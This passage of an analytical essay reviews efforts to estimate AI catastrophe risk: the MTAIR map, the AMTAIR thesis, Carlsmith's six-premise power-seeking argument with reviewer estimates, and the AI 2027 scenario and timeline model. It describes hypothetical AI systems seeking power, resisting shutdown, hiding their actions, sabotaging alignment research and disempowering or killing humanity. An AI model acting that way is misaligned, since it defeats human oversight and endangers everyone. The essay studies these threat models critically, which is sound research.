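| Extreme competition | No | No | Conflicting human interests lead to competition that destroys most of what people value |

The last row shows that solving technical alignment alone would still leave a route to catastrophe open. Someone relying on that plan might reply that this route is very unlikely, and the map alone gives no way to settle whether they are right.

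### Why the numbers stayed a plan

The team intended to collect probabilities from experts, let users replace them with their own, and run Monte Carlo simulations to estimate the chance of each catastrophe. It published the qualitative map and software that could accept such estimates. Englander wrote in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum that the team had not yet got to much of the quantitative part or the formal expert elicitation.

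The number of judgements was one obstacle. For example, the question of whether people will fail to stop an HLMI's dangerous behaviour might have three yes-or-no parents, meaning variables with arrows leading directly to it: whether the system resists correction, whether it hides what it is doing, and whether AI is progressing quickly. An expert would have to give a probability for each of the eight combinations of answers. Each additional parent doubles the number of combinations, so a variable with *n* yes-or-no parents needs 2ⁿ probabilities.

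| Yes-or-no parents | Entries in the table | Expert's time at two minutes per entry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 minutes |
| 5 | 32 | about 1 hour |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 34 hours |

These figures are for a single variable and a single expert. Modellers can avoid most of the work by assuming a rule for how the parent variables combine. An AND gate needs no table, and ten causes that act independently need only about ten numbers. But the rule is another structural assumption, and someone has to judge whether it is true.

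The experts also have to agree on what a question means. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the eighth post in the project's series, explains that asking when HLMI will arrive is unhelpful if people define it differently or reject the concept. Questions about "mesa-optimisers", systems that develop goals of their own during training, are even harder to ask. Researchers disputed the definition, and those who were not already worried about the problem would probably be unable to give a useful answer, so a survey would mostly collect the opinions of people who were worried.

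The team therefore began with a sorting exercise borrowed from anthropology. Participants sorted cards bearing AI safety terms into groups and explained their choices, so that the organisers could see how each person understood the subject. When the team wrote the post, it had tried this only on its own members and had not worked out how to summarise the results except through long qualitative discussion. Recruiting participants was also difficult because the leading researchers had the least time to spare.

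Once it had a full set of answers, the team planned to add "meta-uncertainties", such as the unreliability of long-term forecasts and the chance that the map's structure was wrong. These would have reduced confidence in the final result, much as Ord and his colleagues recommend for calculations that might be flawed. They would also have required more judgements, about matters with even less evidence. The team thought the conceptual map might prove more valuable than the estimates.

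Without estimates, the map is of limited use to someone dividing a budget. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues argue that the wider literature on AI catastrophe describes how harms might happen but is difficult to use directly for ranking precautions, setting risk thresholds or comparing policies.

### An attempt to automate the work

A map of a current debate also has to be kept up to date. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, Meyer (2025) argued that manual modelling failed at this. Meyer estimated that formalising a single argument as MTAIR did took 200 to 400 hours of expert time, and that revising a model meant rebuilding most of it. The estimate is rough, and elsewhere in the thesis Meyer gives only "dozens" of hours. Meyer also writes that MTAIR gathered probabilities through structured expert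 interviews, but the project's own posts treat this as a future task.

Meyer's system, AMTAIR, uses a large language model to turn a written argument into a Bayesian network. The language model first lists the claims in the text and which claims influence which others, using an indented notation called ArgDown. Software then generates a question for each probability the network requires. The language model answers the questions, and the software adds the answers to the notation, builds the network and draws an interactive diagram. Meyer put structure and probabilities in separate steps after early attempts in which about half the claims were subtly wrong, some causes and effects were reversed, and repeated runs gave different structures.

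The separation lets a person check the structure before any numbers go in, but it does not ensure that the numbers come from the text. Meyer's chapter on *AMTAIR* illustrates the method with a short passage saying that rain and a sprinkler each wet the grass, and that people usually leave the sprinkler off when it rains. The finished network has a 20% chance of rain, a 1% chance that the sprinkler is on if it rains and a 40% chance if it does not, but none of these figures are in the passage.

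The example's published table also seems to swap two probabilities. It gives 32.2% for the wet grass and 44.8% for the sprinkler being on. The chance that the sprinkler is on should be 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 32.2%, and the network's other entries imply a chance of about 45% that the grass is wet. The mistake is harmless here, but it would be much harder to spot in a network of disputed claims about AI, where nobody has a strong intuition about the right answer.

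Meyer's main test text was an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives a probability for each of its six premises. AMTAIR produced a network of 23 variables and 29 arrows, which generated more than 100 probability questions. Meyer states that the language model used Carlsmith's estimates where they were available and inferred reasonable values elsewhere, so most of the answers must have been inferences. For example, the network includes four probabilities, ranging from 30% to 90%, that a developer will deploy a possibly misaligned system, depending on whether commercial incentives are strong and whether the AI deceives people. These may be sensible guesses, but a reader could easily mistake them for Carlsmith's estimates.

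Some of the network's numbers are also inconsistent. It gives a 20.8% chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity, a 95% chance of existential catastrophe if that happens, and a 0% chance otherwise. These imply a catastrophe probability of 0.208 × 0.95, or about 20%, but the same excerpt lists it as 5%. Checking that each pair of yes and no probabilities adds up to 100% would not catch this, because every pair does.

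Where a probability is missing, AMTAIR's design calls for assuming maximum uncertainty, which means 50% for an otherwise unconstrained yes-or-no variable. Meyer calls such estimates conservative. They are conservative about how much anyone knows, but if an author omitted a figure because the event seemed far-fetched, 50% would be much higher than the author's own estimate.

#### How Meyer tested it

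For a comparison with human readers, Meyer had two people experienced in formal logic and argument analysis independently convert another paper, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's 2022 study of how near-term AI might contribute to existential risk. They agreed almost perfectly on the central causes and connections, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. One difficulty was wording such as AI "may intensify cyber warfare", to which Meyer thought reasonable readers could assign any probability from 40% to 70%.

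Each person took four to six hours, while AMTAIR processed the paper in under two minutes. Meyer reports that the system consistently found the main causal chain in Carlsmith's argument and that its probabilities fell within the range of human interpretations. The thesis gives no score for how closely AMTAIR's networks matched the human ones and leaves comprehensive validation to future work. Its figure of 70–80% structural accuracy is a level at which Meyer thinks such a system would be useful, not a measured result. The tests give good evidence that the system is fast and some evidence that people can agree on an argument's structure, but little reason to trust the probabilities, because two careful humans could not agree on them.

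This limits what the networks can contribute to policy. In one worked example, Meyer assumes that mandatory safety certification would be 80–90% effective at keeping misaligned systems from being deployed, and finds that it would reduce existential risk from about 5% to about 1.2%. When the probabilities in a chain are multiplied, cutting one by three quarters cuts the total by three quarters, so the result largely restates the assumption about certification. A policymaker would still need evidence about whether certification works.

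### Can readers correct the map?

The main objection to mapping a debate is that the map preserves its makers' view of it. Once the boxes exist, people argue about their contents and may stop looking for what is missing. Cottier and Shah acknowledged that their selection favoured ideas connected with AI systems working against humans. Barrett and Baum covered only AI that improves itself and then seizes control. They added boxes labelled "other", but these don't specify which dangers belong in them.

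Supporters of mapping can reply that an explicit map is easier to correct than assumptions scattered across essays. The introduction to the MTAIR team's series, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, presents the model as preliminary and lists community feedback as a critical secondary goal. The team also published a list of known faults in its account of the outcomes. It had made the logic too black-and-white, ignored the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss of control, and left out worlds in which some HLMI systems are aligned and others are not.

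The comments on the 2019 diagram show that such correction can happen. One reader pointed out that Cottier and Shah had covered accidents but not deliberate misuse of AI, and had left out the question of whether AI developers would be careful by default. Cottier agreed that the question about developers was a crux, and attributed the narrow scope partly to personal interest. Two years later, a new project, MTAIR, at least partly filled the gap. Its map, which Cottier helped to make, included catastrophe caused by the people in charge of an AI project.

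A map can quickly become hard to maintain if its makers do not record why they drew or left out an arrow, because later editors have to work out the reasons again. In another exchange, a reader asked why an arrow ran from goal-directed AGI to humans being economically outcompeted. Cottier had drawn it only a few months earlier but had not written down the reason in detail, and could offer only a probable explanation. The reader had suggested a different connection, which Cottier thought plausible but too weak to fit within the diagram's "clutter budget".

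The reply is most convincing for mistakes that appear on the map. Anyone can see a doubtful arrow and challenge it, but somebody has to think of a missing danger before they can add it. All of MTAIR's catastrophic outcomes also involve HLMI, so a reader who expects the worst harm to come from less capable systems would have to rebuild much of the map rather than just add a box. That reader would still find the assumption more quickly on the map than in a long essay. Editing the full model, however, required a paid Analytica licence.

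Automatic extraction could make rebuilding the map much less work. Researchers could produce separate maps from the writings of people who see the problem differently, and compare them before deciding which structure to use. Each map would need to mark which claims and probabilities the author stated and which the language model supplied. Otherwise the model could fill the gaps in every map with similar guesses, which would look like agreement between the authors.

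## Carlsmith's six-premise argument and the use of extinction probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then an analyst at the American grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, followed a single route to catastrophe and gave a probability for every step, whereas the MTAIR team mapped many routes and mostly left out the numbers. This is the argument Meyer used to test AMTAIR. Carlsmith put the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results, at about 5%. Supporters and critics of such estimates have argued over his report ever since, partly because it shows how he reached that figure.

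The argument rests on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. An AI system that plans ahead may therefore have a reason to acquire money, computers or influence, and to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody wanted it to do these things. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

### The six premises

Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the product rule gives the running total.

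| Premise | Claim | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong reasons to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
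| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems do seek power in these ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
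| Catastrophe | This loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each figure. He doubts the incentives premise mainly because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do most of the useful work. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but a developer only needs one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, and testing should catch many problems beforehand. He also expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings before one that causes a trillion dollars of damage. Damage on that scale would be about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but still far from the end of human control.

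Small changes to the probabilities of the premises can greatly change the overall probability. Raising each by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives an overall probability of about 13%, while lowering each by ten points gives 1.6%. When Carlsmith used low and high values he found plausible, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. He admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

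In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. He had told one critic that he was considering a higher probability for disempowerment, since a world that suffers a trillion-dollar failure may already be close to losing control. Doubling that figure from 40% to 80% would alone bring the original total to 10%. A reader who now regards the timelines premise as settled can set it to 100%, which raises the original total to about 8%.

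Carlsmith's figure includes outcomes in which humanity permanently loses power but survives, although people often list it among estimates of human extinction. It also leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI systems that obey them, so it is not directly comparable to a survey answer about extinction or about AI risk in general.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews of the report, and Carlsmith published twelve of them. The reviewers included philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Open Philanthropy also paid for a review by "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars. It recommended a $231,000 contract for this review with Good Judgment, a forecasting company. The table gives the answers in percentages, from the lowest overall estimate to the highest.

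| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Superforecasters (May 2023) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
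| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |

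Two reviewers' answers do not fit the table. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, answered a three-premise version of the argument and gave an overall figure of more than 77%. An anonymous computer scientist skipped one premise and gave an overall figure below 0.001%.

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both estimated the risk at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought it unlikely that anyone would build such systems by 2070, but very likely that they would cause enormous damage if they were hard to align and people wanted them anyway. The engineer was almost sure that the systems would be built, but expected people to correct them before they did a trillion dollars' worth of harm. If a laboratory built such a system tomorrow, Wallace's remaining answers would imply a risk of about 17%, and the engineer's only 2.5%. An official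 who had seen only the two totals would have expected both to react to that news in the same way.

Nearly everyone agreed that the incentives would be fairly strong. They disagreed much more about when the systems would arrive and whether people would manage to correct them. Thorstad's extremely low total comes almost entirely from two answers, 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. If both were replaced with Carlsmith's 40%, the total would be 0.7%.

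The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far less worried about the last three. Their answers imply a 42% chance that people can build such systems, want them and find them hard to align, twice Carlsmith's 21%. If all three are true, the chance of catastrophe is about 25% by Carlsmith's answers and 0.5% by theirs. They evidently expected society to contain the failures. More research on how hard alignment is would do little to settle this disagreement, but a record of how companies and governments respond to serious AI accidents might.

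Part of the gap comes from judgments about value rather than forecasts. The superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and Carlsmith replied that whether it would be one is largely a question of ethics. Aschenbrenner, who gave 50%, thought that AI systems that escaped correction might have values only slightly different from ours, or even better ones.

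Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on questions so different from those they had been tested on. But he still became somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning, because a high estimate from them would have made him more confident in it.

Researchers have also used the premises as a checklist for gathering evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes a table that matches its own claims to Carlsmith's and marks the ones it examines.

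### Whether long chains push the total down

Several reviewers suspected that the format had produced the low number. Their standard example is a forecast by the American statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each. *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that by late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets put his chance of nomination at 75%. Silver's method would still have given 25%, because two stages remained. But a candidate who has survived four stages has probably shown strengths that will help in the last two.

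The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy" and blames it on three habits. People multiply probabilities without really imagining a world in which the earlier stages have already happened. They forget there may be other ways to reach the same result. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so every added stage lowers the total.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about six premises will give each about 50% and end up near 1 in 64, or 1.6%. With three premises, the same person would end up near 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, so Soares suspected that the number of premises had largely determined the answer.

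The reviewers' numbers give some evidence for the effect. Soares got 77% from three premises and 69% from six, even though he was on guard against the problem. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' answers multiply to 0.2%, but their direct estimate was 1%. These comparisons are all imperfect, since an overall estimate may include routes outside the premises, and the superforecasters' figures are medians, which need not multiply to the median total. But all three gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky's account predicts.

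Carlsmith knew of the problem and had tried a shorter version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also came to about 5%. This would be good evidence that he had avoided the fallacy if he had started from scratch, but he had the longer version in mind and was trying to be consistent with it.

His better defence is that some conclusions do require several things to go wrong. Nobody should give a high probability to winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack, however few premises the claim is split into. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the online post where he first discussed the report with readers, includes his reply that not splitting a claim into premises can hide how much it assumes. If one underlying fact drives several premises, he told Soares, a good argument should state that fact as a separate premise. In Silver's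 case, that premise might have been "Trump is an unusually effective campaigner". For AI, Carlsmith suggested general incompetence in society's response, or very rapid progress once AI reaches a certain level.

Yudkowsky, who had singled out one of Kaufman's estimates as an especially bad example, advised giving up the method altogether. Kaufman (2016) disagreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, pointing out that businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete each step towards a purchase, and that multiplying those estimates works much better for them than guessing the final figure. He conceded that it is hard to imagine surprising events as if they had already happened. Businesses also have an advantage over Carlsmith because they can count how many customers drop out at each step.

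### Routes outside the premises

Soares also thought that the argument treated survival as the default, since catastrophe requires all six things to go wrong. One could just as well list what has to go right. In Soares's illustration, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent, safety-minded research community (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of disaster.

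Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions held. For instance, a less competent community could solve an easy problem. If the chance of survival were still 30% when at least one condition was missing, the overall chance would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%, rather than 22.5%. Soares's list therefore has the same weakness as the one he was criticising, but it biases the estimate towards disaster instead of safety.

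Carlsmith accepted that his total was a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe he described, because it left out cases where a developer releases a dangerous system by accident or builds one out of curiosity with little to gain. He added a percentage point or two for such cases. Soares thought this addition was much too small, but his main example was also accidental release, and beyond that he expected surprises that nobody had listed.

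*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that adding more routes to disaster can exaggerate a risk. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a true probability of 1%, an analyst who gives each one a modest-sounding 5% will report a total of 50% when the right answer is 10%. The total is too high because the analyst is reluctant to give extreme probabilities, a habit that also lowers the total for a long chain of steps that must all occur.

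### A detailed story can seem too likely

A detailed account of how disaster could unfold may also make the disaster easier to believe. Psychologists have found that people sometimes judge a story with added details to be more likely than the same story without them. The detailed version can't be more likely, because each added detail is one more thing that could be false.

Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, discusses a puzzle in which a burglar has a 90% chance of picking each of ten locks. The chance of opening all ten is about 35%, but people reportedly guess much higher. Van Gelder suspects that their guess has some merit, because anyone who watched a burglar open nine locks would conclude that the burglar was skilled and expect the tenth to open too. The high guess is wrong for the puzzle, which fixes the chance at 90% for every lock, but might be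 right for a real safe.

So the burglar's skill plays the same part as Trump's strength as a candidate, and whether a chain makes people overconfident or underconfident depends on how strongly its steps are linked. Carlsmith saw reasons to distrust his story in both directions. He called it "a very specific way things could go", and he thought predictions of that kind usually turned out wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

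The wording of a question can matter even more than the number of steps. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a survey on the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. College graduates who answered in percentages gave a median of 2%. When the researchers first showed people examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for "1 in X" odds, the median was 1 in 30 million. The first median is 600,000 times the second. Most people probably had no firm estimate before they saw the question, and used its format to judge what a normal answer would be.

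### Averaging the estimates

The twelve invited reviewers gave overall estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Any single number drawn from these estimates depends heavily on the method used to combine them. The results below treat "more than 77%" as 77% and "below 0.001%" as 0.001%.

| Method | All twelve reviewers | Without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 17% | 18% |
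| Median | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Geometric average of the odds | 1.3% | 3.4% |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it will not happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. To take the geometric average, the analyst multiplies the twelve odds, takes the twelfth root and converts the result back to a probability. Going from 1% to 0.01% reduces the odds by about the same factor as going from 50% to 1%, so Thorstad's estimate alone can reduce the result by more than half.

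The ordinary average suits an official who thinks that one of the twelve reviewers is right but has no idea which. That official cannot reasonably ignore the one-in-twelve chance that Soares is right, which alone adds more than six percentage points to the average. The geometric average gives more weight to reviewers who are confident that the risk is tiny, which makes sense only if their confidence reflects something they know. Neither average can correct for the choice of whom to invite as reviewers.

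Analysts can also average whole distributions. Suppose someone thinks each of six premises is equally likely to deserve a probability of 20% or 80%. Multiplying the six probabilities gives a total for each of the 64 possible combinations. The average of these totals is 1.6%, the same as if every premise had a probability of 50%. But in 42 of the combinations the total is 0.4% or less, and in one it is 26%. Some analysts conclude from calculations like this that the world is probably a low-risk one, and that finding out which premises are weak would be more useful than refining the average.

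The conclusion depends heavily on the premises being independent. If the right probability is either 20% for every premise or 80% for every premise, perhaps because one fact about AI determines them all, the combined probability is 26% in half the possibilities and the average rises to 13%. Carlsmith noticed a version of this problem when he sampled from ranges for his own premises, which narrowed the spread of results but missed some of the correlations. An official who has to decide before anyone knows which case is true should still use the average, because most of the expected harm comes from the rare high-risk cases.

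### Whether the numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think governments should not rely on any of these figures. They start from a democratic government's duty to justify its decisions. If it restricts the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify, some people and companies will be worse off, and they are entitled to an explanation that does not depend on somebody's hunch.

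They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of cases for extinction caused by AI. Researchers have used animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither helps much in judging whether people will lose control of superintelligent machines. The second is to calculate from a tested theory. Astronomers estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact from the frequency of small impacts and the physics of collisions, but nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government.

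The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's personal judgement, which a good track record could support. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such record is possible for rare catastrophes. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of outscoring the second. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate very small risks without anyone being able to tell.

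This calculation is convincing for disputes about very small probabilities, such as whether a risk is 1% or one in a million, but it does not apply to larger ones. After a hundred forecasts, someone who gives 10% to events that happen 1% of the time will have expected ten of them and seen about one. Much of the disagreement over Carlsmith's premises is about whether a probability should be 20% or 80%, and forecasters can build a record on questions with probabilities like those. The harder problem is that their skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and we cannot tell from their forecasting scores whether it does.

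Narayanan and Kapoor also point to the spread of answers in a months-long 2022 forecasting tournament. The middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The two groups argued but did not converge. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither side moved much in a later structured debate between sceptics and people worried about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high overall, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how large the bias is, and people who dismiss the risk may be less likely to examine it at all.

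They are also right that readers can give numbers more authority than the people who produced them claimed. Carlsmith warned readers to hold his figures lightly and said that his premises were too imprecise for a prediction market. Yet Meyer's *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists his probabilities as 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65% and attaches them to premises that differ from his. It repeats his total of 5%, although the listed figures multiply to 6.4%.

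Defenders of forecasting reply that the alternative is usually vaguer language rather than better evidence. One reader may take "a serious possibility" to mean 20% and another 70%. Defenders also say that forecasts can be useful for events with few precedents. In the winter of 2021–22, commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The combined forecast on the website Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. The forecasters made good sense of conflicting news, but they had other invasions to learn from and found out within weeks whether they were right.

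A stronger reply is that governments cannot avoid making a judgement by declining to state one. Carlsmith observes that people's actions often amount to bets about the future, whether or not they make a forecast. Suppose a trillion-dollar AI failure has probability *p*, and a safety rule costing $5 billion would reduce that chance by a tenth. The rule prevents an expected loss of *p* × $100 billion, so it pays for itself when *p* is above 5%. An official who rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if *p* were below 5%. Stating this threshold lets other people ask why the official thinks the chance is that low, even if the official has no precise estimate.

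For a decision like this one, the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters hardly matters. Carlsmith's answers to the first four premises give a 14% chance that power-seeking AI will cause a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and the superforecasters' answers give 10%. Both figures are well above the threshold, so the official can focus on checking whether the rule would really reduce the risk by a tenth. The disagreement would matter for a more drastic measure that is justified only if the chance of permanent disempowerment is above 3%, because Carlsmith's answers give 5.4% and the superforecasters' give 0.5%. Nobody has a record of forecasting such events that could show which figure is closer, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies in full to that decision.

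## The AI 2027 scenario and its timeline model

Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, so it cannot be checked against events soon. Two of his more worried reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have since published forecasts with much nearer dates. In April 2025 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, released AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI far surpasses people within about three years. It also released a simulation of when AI would match the best programmers at a leading AI company. The story's dates were chosen before the simulation and were not derived from it.

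### The story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2025 and 2026 its AI systems get better at coding and start to speed up its research. By early 2027 they can do nearly all of its programming, and China has stolen the files of its best model. Each generation of AI then helps build the next, and within about a year OpenBrain has a superintelligence. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research. One of them quits and leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

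The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, the AI gains control of government and industry, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the team made the story specific so that people would have something to argue with. They tried to get the main outlines right and accepted that many of the details would be wrong. Lifland recalls assigning a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals the AI develops, which makes *AI 2027* a quantified scenario. But its website calls it a "scenario forecast" and gives its goal as predictive accuracy, so readers had some reason to take it for a prediction.

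Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027, meaning he thought there was a 50% chance it would arrive by then. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but shifting the story by a year would have required a great deal of rewriting. The team kept 2027, which they still saw as the most likely single year or close to it. They built the simulation later, mainly to explain why they found the date plausible.

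### From task length to a date

The simulation forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The project published two versions. One starts from a test of AI research skills and estimates how long AI would take to get from a top score to real work at a company. The other extends a trend in the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and most of the argument since has been about this one. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, reconstructs it from the code. It has four steps:

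1. Measure the length of task that AI can do now. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, times people on research and programming tasks and then sets AI the same tasks. If a model succeeds on 80% of the tasks that take people an hour, its "80% time horizon" is one hour. The simulation starts at 15 minutes.
2. Estimate how quickly the horizon grows. The authors' central estimate was an initial doubling time of 4.5 months.
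3. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose 10 years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. The simulation then adds a few months for the coder to become cheap.
4. Shorten the result, because AI will speed up AI research. If research runs at 1.5 times its normal pace, for instance, a month of normal progress takes 20 days.

The program runs these steps as a Monte Carlo simulation, which produces a spread of dates.

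For the second step the authors considered two kinds of growth. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every T₀ months, then after t months it is:

H = H₀ × 2^(t/T₀)

In the faster-than-exponential growth that the authors chose, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before: 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.65. The time needed for n doublings is:

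T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The table below applies both formulas to Jurkovic's target, Lifland's target, and a target ten times as long as Lifland's. The figures use 2,000 working hours per year and leave out the speed-up in step 4 and the months needed for costs to fall.

| Target horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time needed, exponential | Time needed, faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
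| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 100 years | 19.6 | 88 months | 39 months |

Counting from April 2025, AI reaches the 10-year target in May 2031 on the exponential curve and in May 2028 on the superexponential one. Raising the target to 100 years adds 15 months to the exponential forecast but only about two months to the superexponential one, because doublings that keep getting shorter add up to a finite time. With these settings, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, wherever it starts. titotal reports that a Reddit user started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes, and the median arrival date was still 2035.

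### The critique and the reply

AI 2027's timeline model gave the faster curve a weight of 45%, partly because people seem to need less extra skill to go from one-month to two-month projects than from one-day to two-day ones. The computational physicist titotal doubted that this holds for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones.

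Another reason was that progress had recently sped up. METR had found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024–25, compared with 7 months for 2019–25. The blogger replied that this might be a temporary jump, or a move to a faster but still steady exponential. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update that again put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, which makes a temporary jump less likely but is still consistent with a steady exponential.

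The AI Futures Project made its best argument for faster-than-exponential growth later, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would therefore have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. If such an AI is possible, growth must become faster than exponential at some stage. This is a good argument about the eventual shape of the curve, but it doesn't show when that change begins or that each doubling should take 10% less time. A horizon that grew exponentially until it reached a year, and only then grew faster, would also fit the argument and would give a much later date.

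The original simulation drew random values for other inputs but treated that 10% as certain, so its spread of dates did not reflect the possibility that the right figure was 2% or 20%. titotal also fitted several other curves to METR's data, which matched the past about as well but led to very different futures. The AI 2027 team agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

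The AI Futures Project also accepted that the model had fitted the past badly. When the critic ran it backwards, it gave implausible figures for how much AI had sped up research in earlier years, and it did not match the horizons METR had measured. The group traced most of this to a coding error in how the program filled in the research speed-up between dates. Fixing the error made the faster curve match the past much better and the exponential one match it worse. The group called this luck, because it had not run the test before publishing.

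Fixing that error alone made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. Another critic, Peter Johnson, found further problems, and the project paid each critic $500. With all the corrections, the median under Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

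The physicist titotal thinks nobody should make important decisions with a model unless it has a strong theoretical basis or fits existing data well, and thinks the AI 2027 timeline model does neither. titotal declined to build an alternative model, expecting that yearly probabilities would only "cement overconfidence", and advised people to choose plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

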